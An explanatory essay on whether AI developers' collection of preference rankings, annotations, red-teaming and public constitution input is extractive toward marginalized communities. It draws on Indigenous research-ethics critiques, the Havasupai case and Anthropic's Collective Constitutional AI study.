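# Extractive practices in collecting human preference and red-teaming data from communities

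## How AI developers use human judgments, and when collecting them is extractive

Companies that build AI chatbots depend on people to judge what the chatbots write. These people may rank answers, label text as offensive or harmless, try to provoke a model into misbehaving, or give opinions on the rules it should follow. Many are contractors or survey respondents, but developers and researchers also seek out marginalized groups, meaning people with less social or political power because of a shared trait or position. They often do so because existing models serve those groups badly.

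Some scholars call part of this data collection extractive, a term already used to criticize research on Indigenous, disabled and poor people. They object that a community supplies the knowledge and takes the risks while the developer keeps most of the benefits. Whether that objection applies to a given case depends a good deal on what happens to the judgments after people give them.

### From a ranking to a chatbot

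In an invented example, someone who receives disability benefits asks a chatbot whether a part-time job would put the money at risk. The model drafts two answers. Answer A dryly mentions an earnings limit, a duty to report wages, and an office to call first. Answer B warmly praises the person's courage and confidently assures them that part-time work never affects benefits, which is false. Someone comparing the two will probably pick A if they have lived on benefits, but may well pick B if they never have.

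A language model first learns to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual remedy into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, then optimise the model using those preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and influential example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

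These comparisons are preference data, and they train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The number stands for how much a rater would like the answer. Training pushes down this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 2 between two rewards predicts that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. If most raters preferred B to A, the reward model learns to score answers like B above answers like A. In the last step, the chatbot answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers, so no human needs to look at them. The training algorithm then shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well, with a penalty for changing too much from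 its starting version.

The method worked by its own standard, since labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences it was trained on came from "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a single reward number doesn't record who disagreed. If three raters in forty have ever claimed disability benefits, their preference for one answer over another may look like noise.

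Developers now spend substantial sums on such data. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard much of the early material. Lambert also estimates that millions of dollars' worth of these datasets probably never reach a final model. A contributor therefore can't assume that a ranking changed anything, even when the developer paid for it and meant to use it.

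### Constitutions, labels and attacks

Rankings convey a developer's wishes only indirectly. A constitution, or model specification, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. In Anthropic's original method of training on a constitution, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against written principles, and AI feedback replaces part of the raters' work. For example, a model given a principle against false reassurance about money can mark down answer B before any rater has seen it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), AI supplied the preference labels for harmlessness in the first version of the method, while people still supplied those for helpfulness.

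Developers have since relied more on these documents in training. Claude models use the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to generate training conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic researchers also describe training on machine-written documents that fit the constitution. One sentence in such a constitution may affect more training examples than a rater could rank in a year, so it matters who had a say in it. Value input means the statements or judgments that developers gather to inform these rules. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts for its 2026 constitution. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company also draws on public feedback.

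AI developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public.

In annotation, people label an answer instead of choosing between answers. InstructGPT's contractors marked whether an answer made things up, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, among other things. An annotator should mark answer B as "harmful advice", but only one who knows the benefit rules will see the harm. OpenAI had earlier used a broader label, "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Somebody who has had a payment stopped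 over undeclared wages has less to speculate about, which is one reason to want annotators from the affected group.

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find and fix the fault. With the benefits chatbot, one might pose as a caseworker to see whether the model will describe claimants as frauds. The developer gets the transcripts and a list of weaknesses. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the developer decides what to do about them. The work also places a particular burden on testers. A disabled tester who wants to show that a model demeans disabled people, for example, has to get it to do so and then read the result.

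### Three flows

In all four activities, contributors give time and knowledge, and some tasks expose them to harmful content. The developer gets data, a better model, perhaps a publication, and a reputation for consulting people. In return, contributors may get pay, the results, some control, or a product that works better for them. Collection is extractive when a group contributes knowledge and effort and takes on risk, but does not receive benefit and control in proportion. Reciprocity means giving contributors a return in forms they value, which can include skills, credit or ownership as well as money.

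The difficult part of that definition is "in proportion." In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) look for both a net benefit to participants and a return that is fair given the value of what they contributed. Participants can get the first without the second. A rater who earns $40 for an hour's work may be better off than before, but the $40 may still be tiny next to what the rankings are worth to the company. Birhane and colleagues concede that many of the benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. A clear threshold for proportionality is therefore unlikely, and the term is more useful for comparing two arrangements than for judging one alone.

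Fair pay alone doesn't settle whether data collection is extractive. *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of Vietnamese artifacts so that a company's image generator will depict them properly. The company pays her once. She has no stake in the data or the model, and the company can put the improved generator behind a paywall, so her community may have to pay for an improvement that its own members made possible. A generous fee would make Thuy richer but leave the rest of the arrangement unchanged. Low pay is a separate wrong, and a raise can correct it without changing who has control. Anthropic's published commitment on crowd workers likewise covers fair compensation, safe workplaces and wellness standards, but does not mention results or ownership.

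Much rating work seems to be an ordinary purchase of labor rather than extraction. A contractor paid to pick the better of two limericks has sold an hour's attention and has no further claim on the result, just as a carpenter doesn't own the house. This comparison is weaker for Thuy, because her knowledge comes from a community and the consequences fall on people who never agreed to the work. Dalal and colleagues suggest that textbook publishers might stop consulting or paying Vietnamese people once a machine can draw them accurately, and that others could use the better likenesses for impersonation.

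A developer could also answer that the better model is itself the return. That should count, because if the benefits chatbot stops giving answer B, claimants gain, including those who never ranked anything. But Dalal and colleagues list reasons such gains might not reach people: the price of access, poor internet connections, interfaces that some disabled people can't use, and researchers not always knowing how to turn community feedback into a better model. Their case is speculative, drawn from their experience as AI researchers, and they don't argue against involving communities. It shows how a one-way arrangement could work, but not how common such arrangements are.

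People can also get a return on their work without being paid. Over ten days in 2018, Māori people in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori, for the Te Hiku language technology project. The community kept the data, refused to let companies have it, and insisted that anything built on it primarily benefit Māori. Birhane and colleagues rate the project as highly reciprocal, for reasons unrelated to pay. Similarly, unpaid members of a disabled people's organisation might rank answers for a benefits chatbot that the organisation owns and can switch off, and still get back most of what their work was worth to them.

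Reciprocity can be lost later, when others use a project's results. Masakhane, a grassroots network of over 400 participants in more than 20 countries, built machine translation benchmarks for 39 African languages, and its members set the agenda by vote. Birhane and colleagues see a real risk that companies with more data and computing power could use the results in commercial products and give nothing back.

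Complaints about extraction often come with complaints about scraping and weak consent. Scraping, the mass copying of text and images from the web, also takes from people without return, and some scholars call it extractive too. Its distinctive fault is that nobody asks the people it takes from. Birhane and colleagues hold that people must know they are taking part for it to count as participation, and *Voices in the Loop* (2026) defines participatory AI to exclude projects that only use public data. Extraction in the sense used here can happen even when people sign a consent form, although consent is often weak even for people who know they are working on AI. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, found that data workers mostly had little information, few chances to consent and little agency.

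Unrepresentativeness is a sampling fault and is separate from extraction. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of a country and still be extractive, by using people's answers and never contacting them again. Te Hiku represents only Māori speakers, and that is not a reason to object to it.

### Communities and panels

Members of a community share an identity, place or practice and can in principle act together, whereas members of a survey panel have never met. In one project that Suresh and colleagues review, Anthropic polled a representative sample of 1,000 US adults on principles for a constitution. In a separate 2025 exercise, OpenAI had participants each rank four answers to a prompt by their own preference. Panel members like these can fairly ask for decent pay, an honest account of the purpose and news of the outcome. It is harder to say what collective ownership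 would mean for them, because they don't form a collective.

A community can bargain or refuse as a group, hold data, and remember who has collected data from it before. It also has more to lose, because a few members' answers can affect everyone else in it. Developers can unintentionally blur the distinction between consulting a community and recruiting individuals. If a company recruits 200 wheelchair users one by one through a survey vendor, it gets something close to a community's knowledge without dealing with an organisation that could set terms. Working through an organisation has its own problems. Birhane and colleagues point out that the word "community" can hide who holds power within the group.

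Even developers who want to involve communities have limited room to do so. Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models impose a "participatory ceiling" because one company controls a system that is supposed to suit every setting, while a community's expertise concerns its own. They contrast a teacher who must decide whether respect or clarity matters more in a chatbot with one who draws on what she knows to assess a tutoring tool for her own classroom.

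### What to ask of any exercise

Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions for people planning participatory work. Five questions, some adapted from that list, cover most of what the three flows involve.

- Who set the question? Claimants who rank answers A and B have no way to say that a benefits office shouldn't use a chatbot at all.
- Who can refuse? Individuals should be able to withdraw without harm to themselves or their group. For a community there is the further matter of whether it can refuse collectively, and whether the developer would then just recruit its members separately.
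- Who owns the result? This covers the rankings, the model and any publication. Lambert notes that default contracts with data vendors often forbid the buyer to release the data openly, so a developer that wanted to share it with contributors might find that it had signed the right away.
- Who hears back? Reporting back means telling contributors what the developer found, what it did with their input and what it rejected.
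- What changed? Without records this is close to unanswerable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" to document people's input and its influence across vendors and over time. At present, Lambert observes, outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model behaves as the instructions to its annotators intended. They can at least put the benefits question to the finished chatbot and see whether it still gives answer B, though a better answer wouldn't tell them whose judgment had produced it.

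## The critique of repeated, one-way research on marginalized groups

Indigenous communities were asking researchers similar questions decades before companies began training chatbots on people's rankings. *Decolonizing Methodologies*, by the Māori education scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith (1999), lists eight questions that such communities often ask, including whose research it is, who owns it, who framed its scope and who will benefit. A researcher can seem to answer all eight correctly and still fail because, according to Smith, people also want to know whether the researcher has a good heart and can fix the generator.

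### What the communities saw

Smith starts from the premise that research and European colonialism developed together, and that colonized people remember them together. Someone once filled the skulls of Māori ancestors with millet seed and treated the amount as a measure of mental capacity. Smith's critique extends beyond such episodes to the work of researchers who lived in communities and were often liked and respected there. In Smith's account, the greater danger lay in the policies that research then helped to legitimize, which reached into every part of people's lives.

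The argument also depends on who benefited from the research. Researchers tend to assume that their work benefits humanity and that they are fit to judge this. In the communities' view, research repeated what people already knew, suggested things that wouldn't work, and "made careers for people who already had jobs". Smith has often heard members of different Indigenous communities say that they are the most researched people in the world. This can't be true of all of them, but Smith cares less about the remark's accuracy than about the weariness and cynicism behind it.

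Despite these criticisms, Smith does not reject research. Retelling the history may help people make sense of their experience, but it "does not prevent someone from dying", and many of these communities are poor and ill. Smith mainly recommends that Indigenous people become researchers themselves and pursue their own priorities, and gives outsiders little direct advice.

Smith also argues that researchers should report back more than once. One of Smith's students travelled back to give copies of her work to the people she had interviewed, and found the family waiting with a meal. Smith says researchers should share the theories and analysis behind their results instead of "pamphlet knowledge", and that it is arrogant to assume people won't follow the deeper issues.

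Smith then describes 25 kinds of project that Indigenous communities were pursuing in the 1990s. In an "intervening" project, the community invites the researchers in and sets the limits, and the agencies involved must be willing to change their policies, programmes or staff training. If a study of the benefits chatbot worked this way, a claimants' organisation would ask for it, and the benefits office would accept beforehand that it might have to change how it used the chatbot. "Celebrating survival" projects record what communities have managed to keep. Smith contrasts them with outside researchers' long habit of documenting decline and assimilation.

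### Research that records only damage

Eve Tuck's open letter *Suspending Damage* (2009) criticizes that habit. Tuck's family comes from St. Paul Island in Alaska, and scientists studied people of her grandmother's generation while concealing the purposes of the studies. But the letter is mostly about well-meant "damage-centered" research, which Tuck defines as research that sets out to establish harm in order to achieve reparation.

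A theory of change is an assumption about how a study will lead to improvement. Tuck thinks damage-centered researchers have borrowed theirs from the courtroom, where lawyers prove an injury so that whoever caused it has to pay. Communities put up with this kind of data gathering because they expect it to bring money, rights or political wins, but Tuck doubts that it reliably does. As people retell the findings, they tend to leave out the history of racism and colonization, which leaves a picture of broken people that members of the community may come to believe themselves.

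The main example is a set of tests that the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark ran in the 1940s. They showed Black children aged three to five a white doll and a black one, and asked questions such as which they liked to play with best and which looked bad. The children tended to prefer the white doll. Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer who argued against segregated schools, compared his use of the tests to calling experts to testify about the damage from a car accident. The US Supreme Court drew on the results in *Brown v. Board of Education*, its 1954 ruling against school segregation. Other findings got much less attention. Tuck notes that in an earlier version of the study, white children of the same age preferred black dolls, as did seven-year-old Black children.

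Marshall won, which makes this a slightly awkward example. Tuck acknowledges the ruling's tremendous effect and suggests that its underlying theory of change may help explain why racial hierarchies persisted 55 years later. That may be right, but the persistence of those hierarchies doesn't show that a fuller account of the children would have achieved more. Tuck asks whether the gains are worth the long-term harm of people thinking of themselves as damaged, but measures neither. Tuck also reports a friendly disagreement with the Indigenous scholar Sandy Grande, who would call some of the same narratives stories of colonization.

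Tuck proposes research based on desire, which covers people's hopes and knowledge as well as their suffering. A project with young co-researchers in New York City studied the GED, a credential people can earn instead of a high-school diploma. Existing studies treated it as nearly worthless, yet more and more young people were choosing it. The group found that GED numbers rose as the state's exams became more important for graduation. School staff were encouraging some students to leave, especially those they saw as disruptive or unlikely to pass. The students valued the GED partly as a way out of schools they found dehumanizing. Researchers looking only for damage might have concluded that the students were making bad choices.

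In the letter, Tuck credits earlier researchers with exposing inhumane living conditions and says there was a time and place for such work, but now calls for a moratorium. During the moratorium, communities would rethink what research can do for them, write and enforce their own ethics guidelines, and decide what role, if any, academics should have.

### The case for refusing

Five years later, Tuck and Yang (2014), in *R-Words*, extended this into a broader argument for limits on research, organised around three claims they call axioms.

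Tuck and Yang's first axiom is that universities invite oppressed people to speak, but only about their pain. They suggest that academics treat pain as proof of authenticity. While teaching writing to Southeast Asian refugee students, Yang learned that well-meaning teachers kept encouraging the students to write about themselves as victims. Letting people help run a study doesn't necessarily solve this, since community members who choose the topic often choose to study their own losses.

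Tuck and Yang's second axiom holds that universities don't deserve some knowledge. In their view, academics build up intellectual and financial capital "while informants give a part of themselves away". A signed consent form is a poor safeguard because it treats shared knowledge as one person's property. Someone's DNA also belongs in a sense to their relatives and descendants, and they think the same is true of stories. If they are right, a company that gets signatures from 200 wheelchair users still hasn't obtained permission from wheelchair users as a group.

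Tuck and Yang's third axiom is that research may not be the intervention that is needed. Sometimes the researcher already knows what the study should say, or the intended audience is completely unwilling to hear it. Sometimes the study only adds academic legitimacy to what a community already knows. Tuck and Yang suggest letters, billboards, speaking tours or art instead.

"R-Words: Refusing Research" recommends refusal, by a community or a researcher, and argues that it is more than a "no". Its model is the anthropologist Audra Simpson's work in Kahnawake, the Mohawk nation to which she belongs. Simpson asked a man there about the painful question of who counts as a member, and he said that no one seemed to know. She understood that he did know and was telling her to stop. She left his situation out and wrote about how people there understood citizenship.

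Refusal has drawbacks, since readers of a study can't check what its author left out, and officials can more easily ignore a problem that nobody documents. Tuck and Yang would answer that academics already limit what counts as knowledge but disguise those limits. That seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks research has no limits, but it doesn't help much with deciding which limits are good. They decline to give a general rule because, they argue, every refusal depends on its own history.

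### How people get tired of research

Over-research means researchers approach the same people too often, and research fatigue is the reluctance that can follow. The sociologist Tom Clark (2008), in *'We're Over-Researched Here!'*, observed that writers often mentioned both but hadn't investigated them empirically in qualitative research. He analysed how researchers themselves explained fatigue. The causes he identified from their accounts were a lack of visible change, growing indifference to taking part, and practical burdens such as cost, time and organization.

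These explanations are second-hand because they come from researchers. A researcher whose emails go unanswered may not know whether the reason was disappointment, a bad week or dislike of the topic. Still, the first cause matches what Smith heard from the communities. Clark's later review, *Being a burden* (2025), describes requests that can become numerous and demanding while offering little reward, and notes that some communities are growing resistant.

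Researchers don't choose groups at random. *'You can't move in Hackney without bumping into an anthropologist'* (Neal, Mohan and colleagues, 2016) draws on fieldwork in multicultural areas of England to examine why certain places attract so much attention from researchers. Most earlier work on over-research focused on relations with participants. Career pressure is probably another reason. Tuck and Yang describe how universities push new researchers to finish quickly and to study whoever is easiest to reach, often people in distress. They add that students from underrepresented groups may feel pressure to provide access to their own communities.

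Mayssoun Sukarieh and Stuart Tannock's 2013 case study of over-research in Shatila, a Palestinian refugee camp in Beirut, draws on interviews with residents. Sukarieh and Tannock argue that over-researched communities tend to be poor or marginalized, to have lived through a crisis or resisted their conditions, and to be easy for outside researchers to reach. Residents felt that study after study had failed to bring the change they hoped for.

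These accounts suggest a cycle in which a helpful organisation answers one request, its name circulates, and more requests arrive. Each new team considers its own study small and reasonable, even when it is the tenth questionnaire the organisation's staff have received that year. If some people then withdraw, those who remain are presumably asked more often. A group can be over-researched and still be poorly understood. Tuck writes of urban and Native communities that feel overresearched yet invisible, because studies keep showing the same side of them.

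### The Havasupai blood samples

The dispute between the Havasupai Tribe of the Grand Canyon and Arizona State University shows how one-way research can go wrong even when people agreed to take part. Tuck and Yang recount that the tribe allowed a university researcher to collect blood samples for a study of diabetes. She and her students then used the samples in many other genetic studies, including work on schizophrenia and on the tribe's geographic origins.

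Members of the Havasupai tribe learned of this only years after giving blood. Some of the theories the researchers tested contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its history, which was relevant to its land claims. The samples stayed in a campus freezer, and academics used them to publish more than two dozen papers and earn doctorates, tenure and promotions.

In a settlement reported by the *New York Times* in 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the Havasupai tribe and return the remaining blood. Tuck and Yang blame deceptive practices. The researcher defended her work, and the consent form did describe the research broadly, as a study of the causes of behavioral and medical disorders. The two sides disagreed about what people had agreed to, and a carefully worded form might have protected the university without addressing the Havasupai's objections.

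The complaint can be hard to see because the later studies physically injured nobody. Tuck and Yang argue that the misconduct lay in the stories researchers told using the blood. A claim about the Havasupai's origins concerns every member of the tribe, including those who never gave a sample, so no individual donor could have authorized it for everyone.

San leaders in South Africa addressed both consent and benefit in the San Code of Research Ethics, which they launched in 2017. The code requires respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care, and says researchers should follow the San's own process for approving studies. Under the code, researchers owe respect to the community as well as to individuals, and promising feedback but never giving it is disrespectful. Honesty includes using clear rather than academic language. The code's examples of non-monetary benefits include chances to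 take part as co-researchers, the sharing of skills, and jobs for translators and research assistants. Under rules like these, the Arizona researchers would have had to go back to the tribe before studying schizophrenia.

### What carries over to AI

Dalal and colleagues, who invented the case of Thuy and the Vietnamese photographs, make a related argument about AI. They claim that expertise moves from marginalized communities to the owners of models, without structures that give those communities a continuing say or ownership. Developers often justify this with what Dalal and colleagues call "trickle-down" logic, the idea that a better model will reduce stereotypes and eventually benefit the community.

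The last step is doubtful. A more accurate image generator might make Vietnamese people more visible in advertising, for example, but Dalal and colleagues cite media research finding that representation alone doesn't change a group's material circumstances. Social, political and economic conditions must also support the change. The community must also rely on the company to stop others from misusing its likeness, and the necessary restrictions may reduce the company's profits. Dalal and colleagues want developers to tell participants which benefits they can realistically expect and what those benefits depend on.

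This resembles Tuck's complaint about theories of change. In both cases, somebody asks a community to give something now for the sake of a later gain, but nobody has closely examined how that gain will come about.

The problem of reuse is almost the same for preference data. Suppose claimants rank answers for the benefits chatbot and explain in writing how people with irregular wages manage their reporting. The developer later licenses the material to a contractor that builds software to flag suspicious claims. Every claimant may have signed a form permitting "research and product development", just as the Havasupai donors signed a broad form. The new use still works against the people who supplied the knowledge, and against claimants who never took part. It would also be harder to undo than the misuse of blood samples, which a university can return, because a company that deletes its data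 files still has the model it trained on them.

Some AI researchers do respect such limits. *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (Russo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group of quantitative researchers interviewed more than 20 practitioners, including social workers and lawyers, over three years. The practitioners had agreed to summaries on a blog and had editorial control over them. When the researchers later wanted to write an academic paper, they had no consent to use the interviews as research data, so they analysed their own experiences instead, which made the paper more modest but kept to the agreement.

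The critique of repeatedly asking communities for accounts of harm also applies, at least partly, to AI testing. Developers recruit disabled people to find demeaning answers, or ask members of an ethnic group to label slurs, so participants are again asked to speak mainly about what hurts them. Dalal and colleagues warn that many such exercises expose participants to psychologically harmful material. Tuck's comparison with litigation fits less well, because a researcher who documents poverty usually has to persuade a court or a legislature to act, while a developer that receives a list of demeaning answers can change the model directly. Asking for evidence of damage therefore makes more sense in AI testing, provided that the developer acts on it.

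A developer that collects only examples of harm from disabled people learns what its model shouldn't say to them, but very little about what they would like it to do. Wang, Epps and colleagues, in *AI for Abolition* (2025), started with what people would like a model to do. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice in the United States, who try to repair harm without relying on punishment and had nearly 100 years of experience between them. The team then asked six of them to check its findings and, in the same session, to imagine technology that could support their work. The resulting standards for a language model include avoiding the language of punishment and encouraging practitioners to lean on their community.

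Wang and colleagues call their approach anti-extractivist, and they plan to favour the simplest model that meets the practitioners' needs, since the community has few resources. The project's design addresses several of the complaints above, but it does not guarantee that the practitioners will end up with something useful, and the project was still in progress when they described it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

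Much of the critique assumes that the group studied is a people with a shared history and a claim to govern itself. Tuck and Yang caution against moving Indigenous ideas of sovereignty into other settings or turning them into a metaphor. An anonymous survey panel has no territory or tribal council, and no collective story that a developer could misuse. The critique applies most directly when developers work with Indigenous peoples. It probably applies in a weaker form to groups such as disabled people, who have organisations and a history with researchers but no government.

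Commercial data work also differs in its contracts. Someone who labels text for a company has usually agreed to work for money, with no promise that the project will help their community. A worker who expected only wages can't feel misled about social change, which removes one source of the disappointment Clark describes. A contract could also limit the data to named uses, but a company has good reason to write that clause as broadly as it can. If it does, the worker has no legal complaint about later uses, but the original objection to reuse remains.

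Contributors may also benefit directly from a better model, whereas the Havasupai gained nothing obvious from a study of their origins. If claimants refused to take part, the chatbot might keep giving answer B. A group that refuses a university study usually loses very little, but one that refuses to help with a widely used model may be stuck with its mistakes. This gives developers a strong reason to keep asking marginalized groups for help, and leaves those groups less free to refuse.

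So far there is only indirect evidence on whether AI studies are causing research fatigue. Clark's findings concern qualitative social research, and Dalal and colleagues argue from an invented case, so neither measures fatigue from AI studies. Wang and colleagues report considerable distrust of AI in marginalized communities, which they link both to the harm AI has done and to the shortcomings of social justice research in computing. But people can distrust a technology without ever having been surveyed, so distrust is not the same as fatigue. To measure fatigue, someone would need to count how many requests particular organisations, such as disability charities, receive from AI developers and researchers each year, how often they decline, and what reasons they give.

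## Public input on the rules a model is trained to follow

Developers have mostly asked survey panels, rather than communities, about a model's rules, so research fatigue is a smaller concern here than how the answers are used. Someone has to pick the participants, choose what they see, discard unusable answers, turn the rest into rules and decide whether to train a model on them. In the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, the companies and their research partners made almost all of these decisions.

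### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in technology, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The organisers promised to use the rules to instruct the chatbot directly, and told people that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

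A survey company supplied 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools, and they didn't balance it by disability either. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The filter probably excluded people who pay less attention to technology news. The researchers assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but reading about generative AI and discussing it is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT.

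Participants used Polis, open-source software for large online consultations. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add new ones for others to vote on. Participants did not discuss the statements with each other. The researchers changed the software so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicate and nonsensical statements.

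The researchers also wrote 21 seed statements, because participants in pilots without them were often confused about what to suggest. They took seven from Anthropic's existing constitution and chose the rest to cover a range of views. One seed was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds affected the outcome much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

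Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant suggestions. Where they could, they rewrote badly phrased statements instead of deleting them. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This was sensible engineering, but it narrows what people can ask for. If a claimant had written that benefits offices shouldn't use chatbots at all, the researchers would presumably have deleted that statement too.

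### How a statement got into the constitution

The researchers could have taken the statements with the most votes, but then a large group might have outvoted a smaller one every time. They used a measure called group-aware consensus instead. Polis first places each person on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who voted alike sit close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, slightly more than the official sample.) A statement's score is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

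group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B agree with a statement. It would win a simple vote with about 69% support, but its score would be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, well below the constitution's cutoff of 0.723. Even a statement with 85% support in both groups would narrowly miss the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not because of any view about how much agreement is enough. That document, which they call the Standard constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They thought training was more likely to succeed if the two documents were of similar length. The median statement scored 0.70, so a typical one only just missed the cutoff and might have been included if Anthropic's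 document had been longer.

Group-aware consensus protects a minority that forms its own cluster, but gives much less protection to one that doesn't. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups claim disability benefits, and they all vote against the statement "The AI should encourage people to come off benefits" while everyone else votes for it. The score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the statement passes easily. If a tenth of the other participants also object, it still scores 0.73 and passes. If the claimants were a separate group, their agreement rate of zero would make the score zero. But Polis groups people by their votes, not by who they are, so claimants who vote like everyone else on honesty, politeness and privacy will end up in the same clusters as other participants.

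A group this small would also have cast few votes on each statement. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average, with roughly seven from people in the 5% minority. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group because they were concerned about privacy and didn't want to suggest that their participants spoke for particular groups. They acknowledge that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalized people are adequately represented. Their reasons are fair, but without a breakdown the published analysis can't show whether a principle was unpopular with the people it concerned.

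The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging changed the emphasis somewhat. For example, ten statements about objectivity became four. The researchers merged statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic's constitution did not go through this step, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

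### What the public kept and dropped

The final text, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles. The seed statement about marginalized communities is not among them. The researchers had no reason to moderate out their own seed, so it presumably scored below 0.723, which can be checked against the anonymised votes they released. Of the 21 seeds, they had marked eight as potentially controversial, and only the one about not endorsing conspiracy theories has a real counterpart in the final text. The other seven include one about correcting historical injustices and one about protecting free speech.

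Most of the principles that passed are hard to object to, and some are very vague, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" or is "most worthwhile". Huang and colleagues also calculated how divisive each statement was, as 1 minus the gap between the share of voters who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, so on a typical statement one side led by about 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. That seems optimistic, since few people would vote against a principle such as honesty, and they concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

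The public version of the constitution does less than Anthropic's own for people outside the United States, who had no vote on it. Four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's version were about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialized backgrounds. The researchers offered participants a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but nothing like it appears in the public version.

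None of the seed statements mentioned disability, but participants submitted three statements about it, and the merged version passed. Under this principle, the model should prefer answers that are accessible to disabled people, show understanding of them and adapt to their needs. Anthropic's constitution had no close match. The wording may explain why this principle passed and the one about marginalized communities didn't, because making answers accessible takes nothing away from other users, while "prioritize" in the other principle implies that other people get lower priority. It isn't known whether any of the people who proposed the disability principle were disabled.

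### What the trained model did differently

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed, so any differences between the models should come from the constitutions. The models differed little on most tests.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
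| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two of them predicts how often one player will beat the other. Here paid raters chatted with two models at once and picked the response they preferred. A gap of 22 points means they would choose the Standard model's response as less harmful about 53% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. (The original table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but Huang and colleagues discuss it as harmlessness.) If anything, raters found the model trained on the publicly written rules slightly less safe.

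The clearest gain was on BBQ, a social bias test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. A question might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which is unreliable. The right answer is that there's no way to tell. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may be the reason.

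This is good evidence that the choice of constitution changed something, though each constitution was used in only one training run, and another run might give a smaller difference. It is weaker evidence about the disability principle, because the two constitutions differed in dozens of other ways. The principle is also about accessibility, which BBQ doesn't measure. A benefits chatbot could avoid every stereotype in the test and still give answer B, the friendly but false assurance that part-time work never affects benefits.

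Researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The Public model was two to three percentage points less representative of every group, probably because it declined to give political opinions more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People may therefore want a chatbot to behave in ways that make its answers less like their own.

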